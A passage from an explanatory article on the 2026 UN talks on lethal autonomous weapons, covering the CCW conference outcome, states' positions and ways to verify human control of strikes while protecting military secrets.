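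The conference ended on 21 November with less than either. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), an AFP report, quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as saying that the 128 member states had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", but the choice of verb may not matter much, because the UN also used "elaborate" for the cybercrime treaty it adopted in 2024. The word "instrument" may matter more, because it can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and the agreement doesn't specify which.

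The numbers were lopsided, and they differ because they answer different questions:

| Measure of support | States |
|---|---|
| Voted on 29 October, in a UN General Assembly committee, for the CCW to advance to negotiations | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining |
| Backed binding rules on a short timetable at the conference | about 100 |
| Had declared themselves ready to negotiate by early September | 76, of which 70 are CCW members |

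Seventy states are a majority of the CCW's 128 members, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The five states that voted against the October resolution were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

Russia was the most obstructive country in Geneva. Its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. In September, Russia's delegate had said that existing law is enough and that these weapons could even reduce harm, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also opposes binding rules, and Løvold describes both countries as preferring open-ended discussion and voluntary guidelines. Austria, one of the seven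 countries behind the stronger proposal, had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Campaigners saw it as two more years of delay. Thöni said the coming work was to sort out which weapons the law forbids and which it should regulate. Choosing inspectors would come well after that.

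Some observers and former military officials want states to consider leaving the UN framework if the talks stall. The mine and cluster munition bans came about this way after consensus talks in the CCW failed to produce them, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty among willing states could have a real inspectorate much sooner. Its inspectors would examine the forces least likely to object, but this would still be useful if those forces buy the same software as everyone else and the inspectors learn to read its records.

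### The secrecy objection and the replies

Armed forces have good reasons to refuse outsiders access to their records. An engagement record can reveal where a sensor was, how sharp its pictures are, which radio was tapped and how a weapon recognises a tank. An enemy who knows how the weapon recognises a tank can paint decoys to fool it. When Türkiye accepted the September report, it stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

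Altmann's plan to release records later solves part of this problem. It works well for a ship's position, which is worthless to an enemy after a few months. But the quality of a camera may stay secret for 20 years, and an informant may need protection for life. Planned strikes on buildings usually involve these longer-lasting secrets, because what the officer knew about the target is often the intelligence itself.

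Inspections can also limit what inspectors see. Under the chemical convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and offer inspectors a random selection of rooms. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure a sealed container of weapons plutonium and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors could confirm the contents without learning the design. A similar device could check whether an engagement record shows that the command came before the shot and that the footage was less than an hour old, but not whether the officer had thought about the footage.

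Someone has to watch the recording to judge whether control was real. This could be a trusted intermediary, such as a judge or a retired officer from a country both sides accept, who watches it in a secure room and reports only a conclusion. Israel allowed something like this when Mark Binskin reviewed the World Central Kitchen strike for Australia. But the public has to take the intermediary's word, and the host decides what the intermediary sees. Codes lodged in advance would help with the second problem, since the intermediary could check that the recording was the original.

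States could also begin with voluntary steps, which commit them to little. More than 50 have endorsed a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI, which calls on states to let their own defence personnel audit the methods and data behind these systems. Such audits are useful within an armed force but don't help anyone outside it.

The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is a more promising precedent. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other dangerously, so the two navies agreed on signals and rules of behaviour. Officers then met every year, away from the press, to review incidents. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American analysts, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021.

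Such meetings suit near misses between armed forces, where each side knows something happened and wants to prevent a repeat. An officer from the other side might well ask why a drone turned towards his ship and whether anyone was watching it. The arrangement worked in 1972 because both navies had sailors at risk, but nobody at such a meeting would represent the people living next door to the warehouse.
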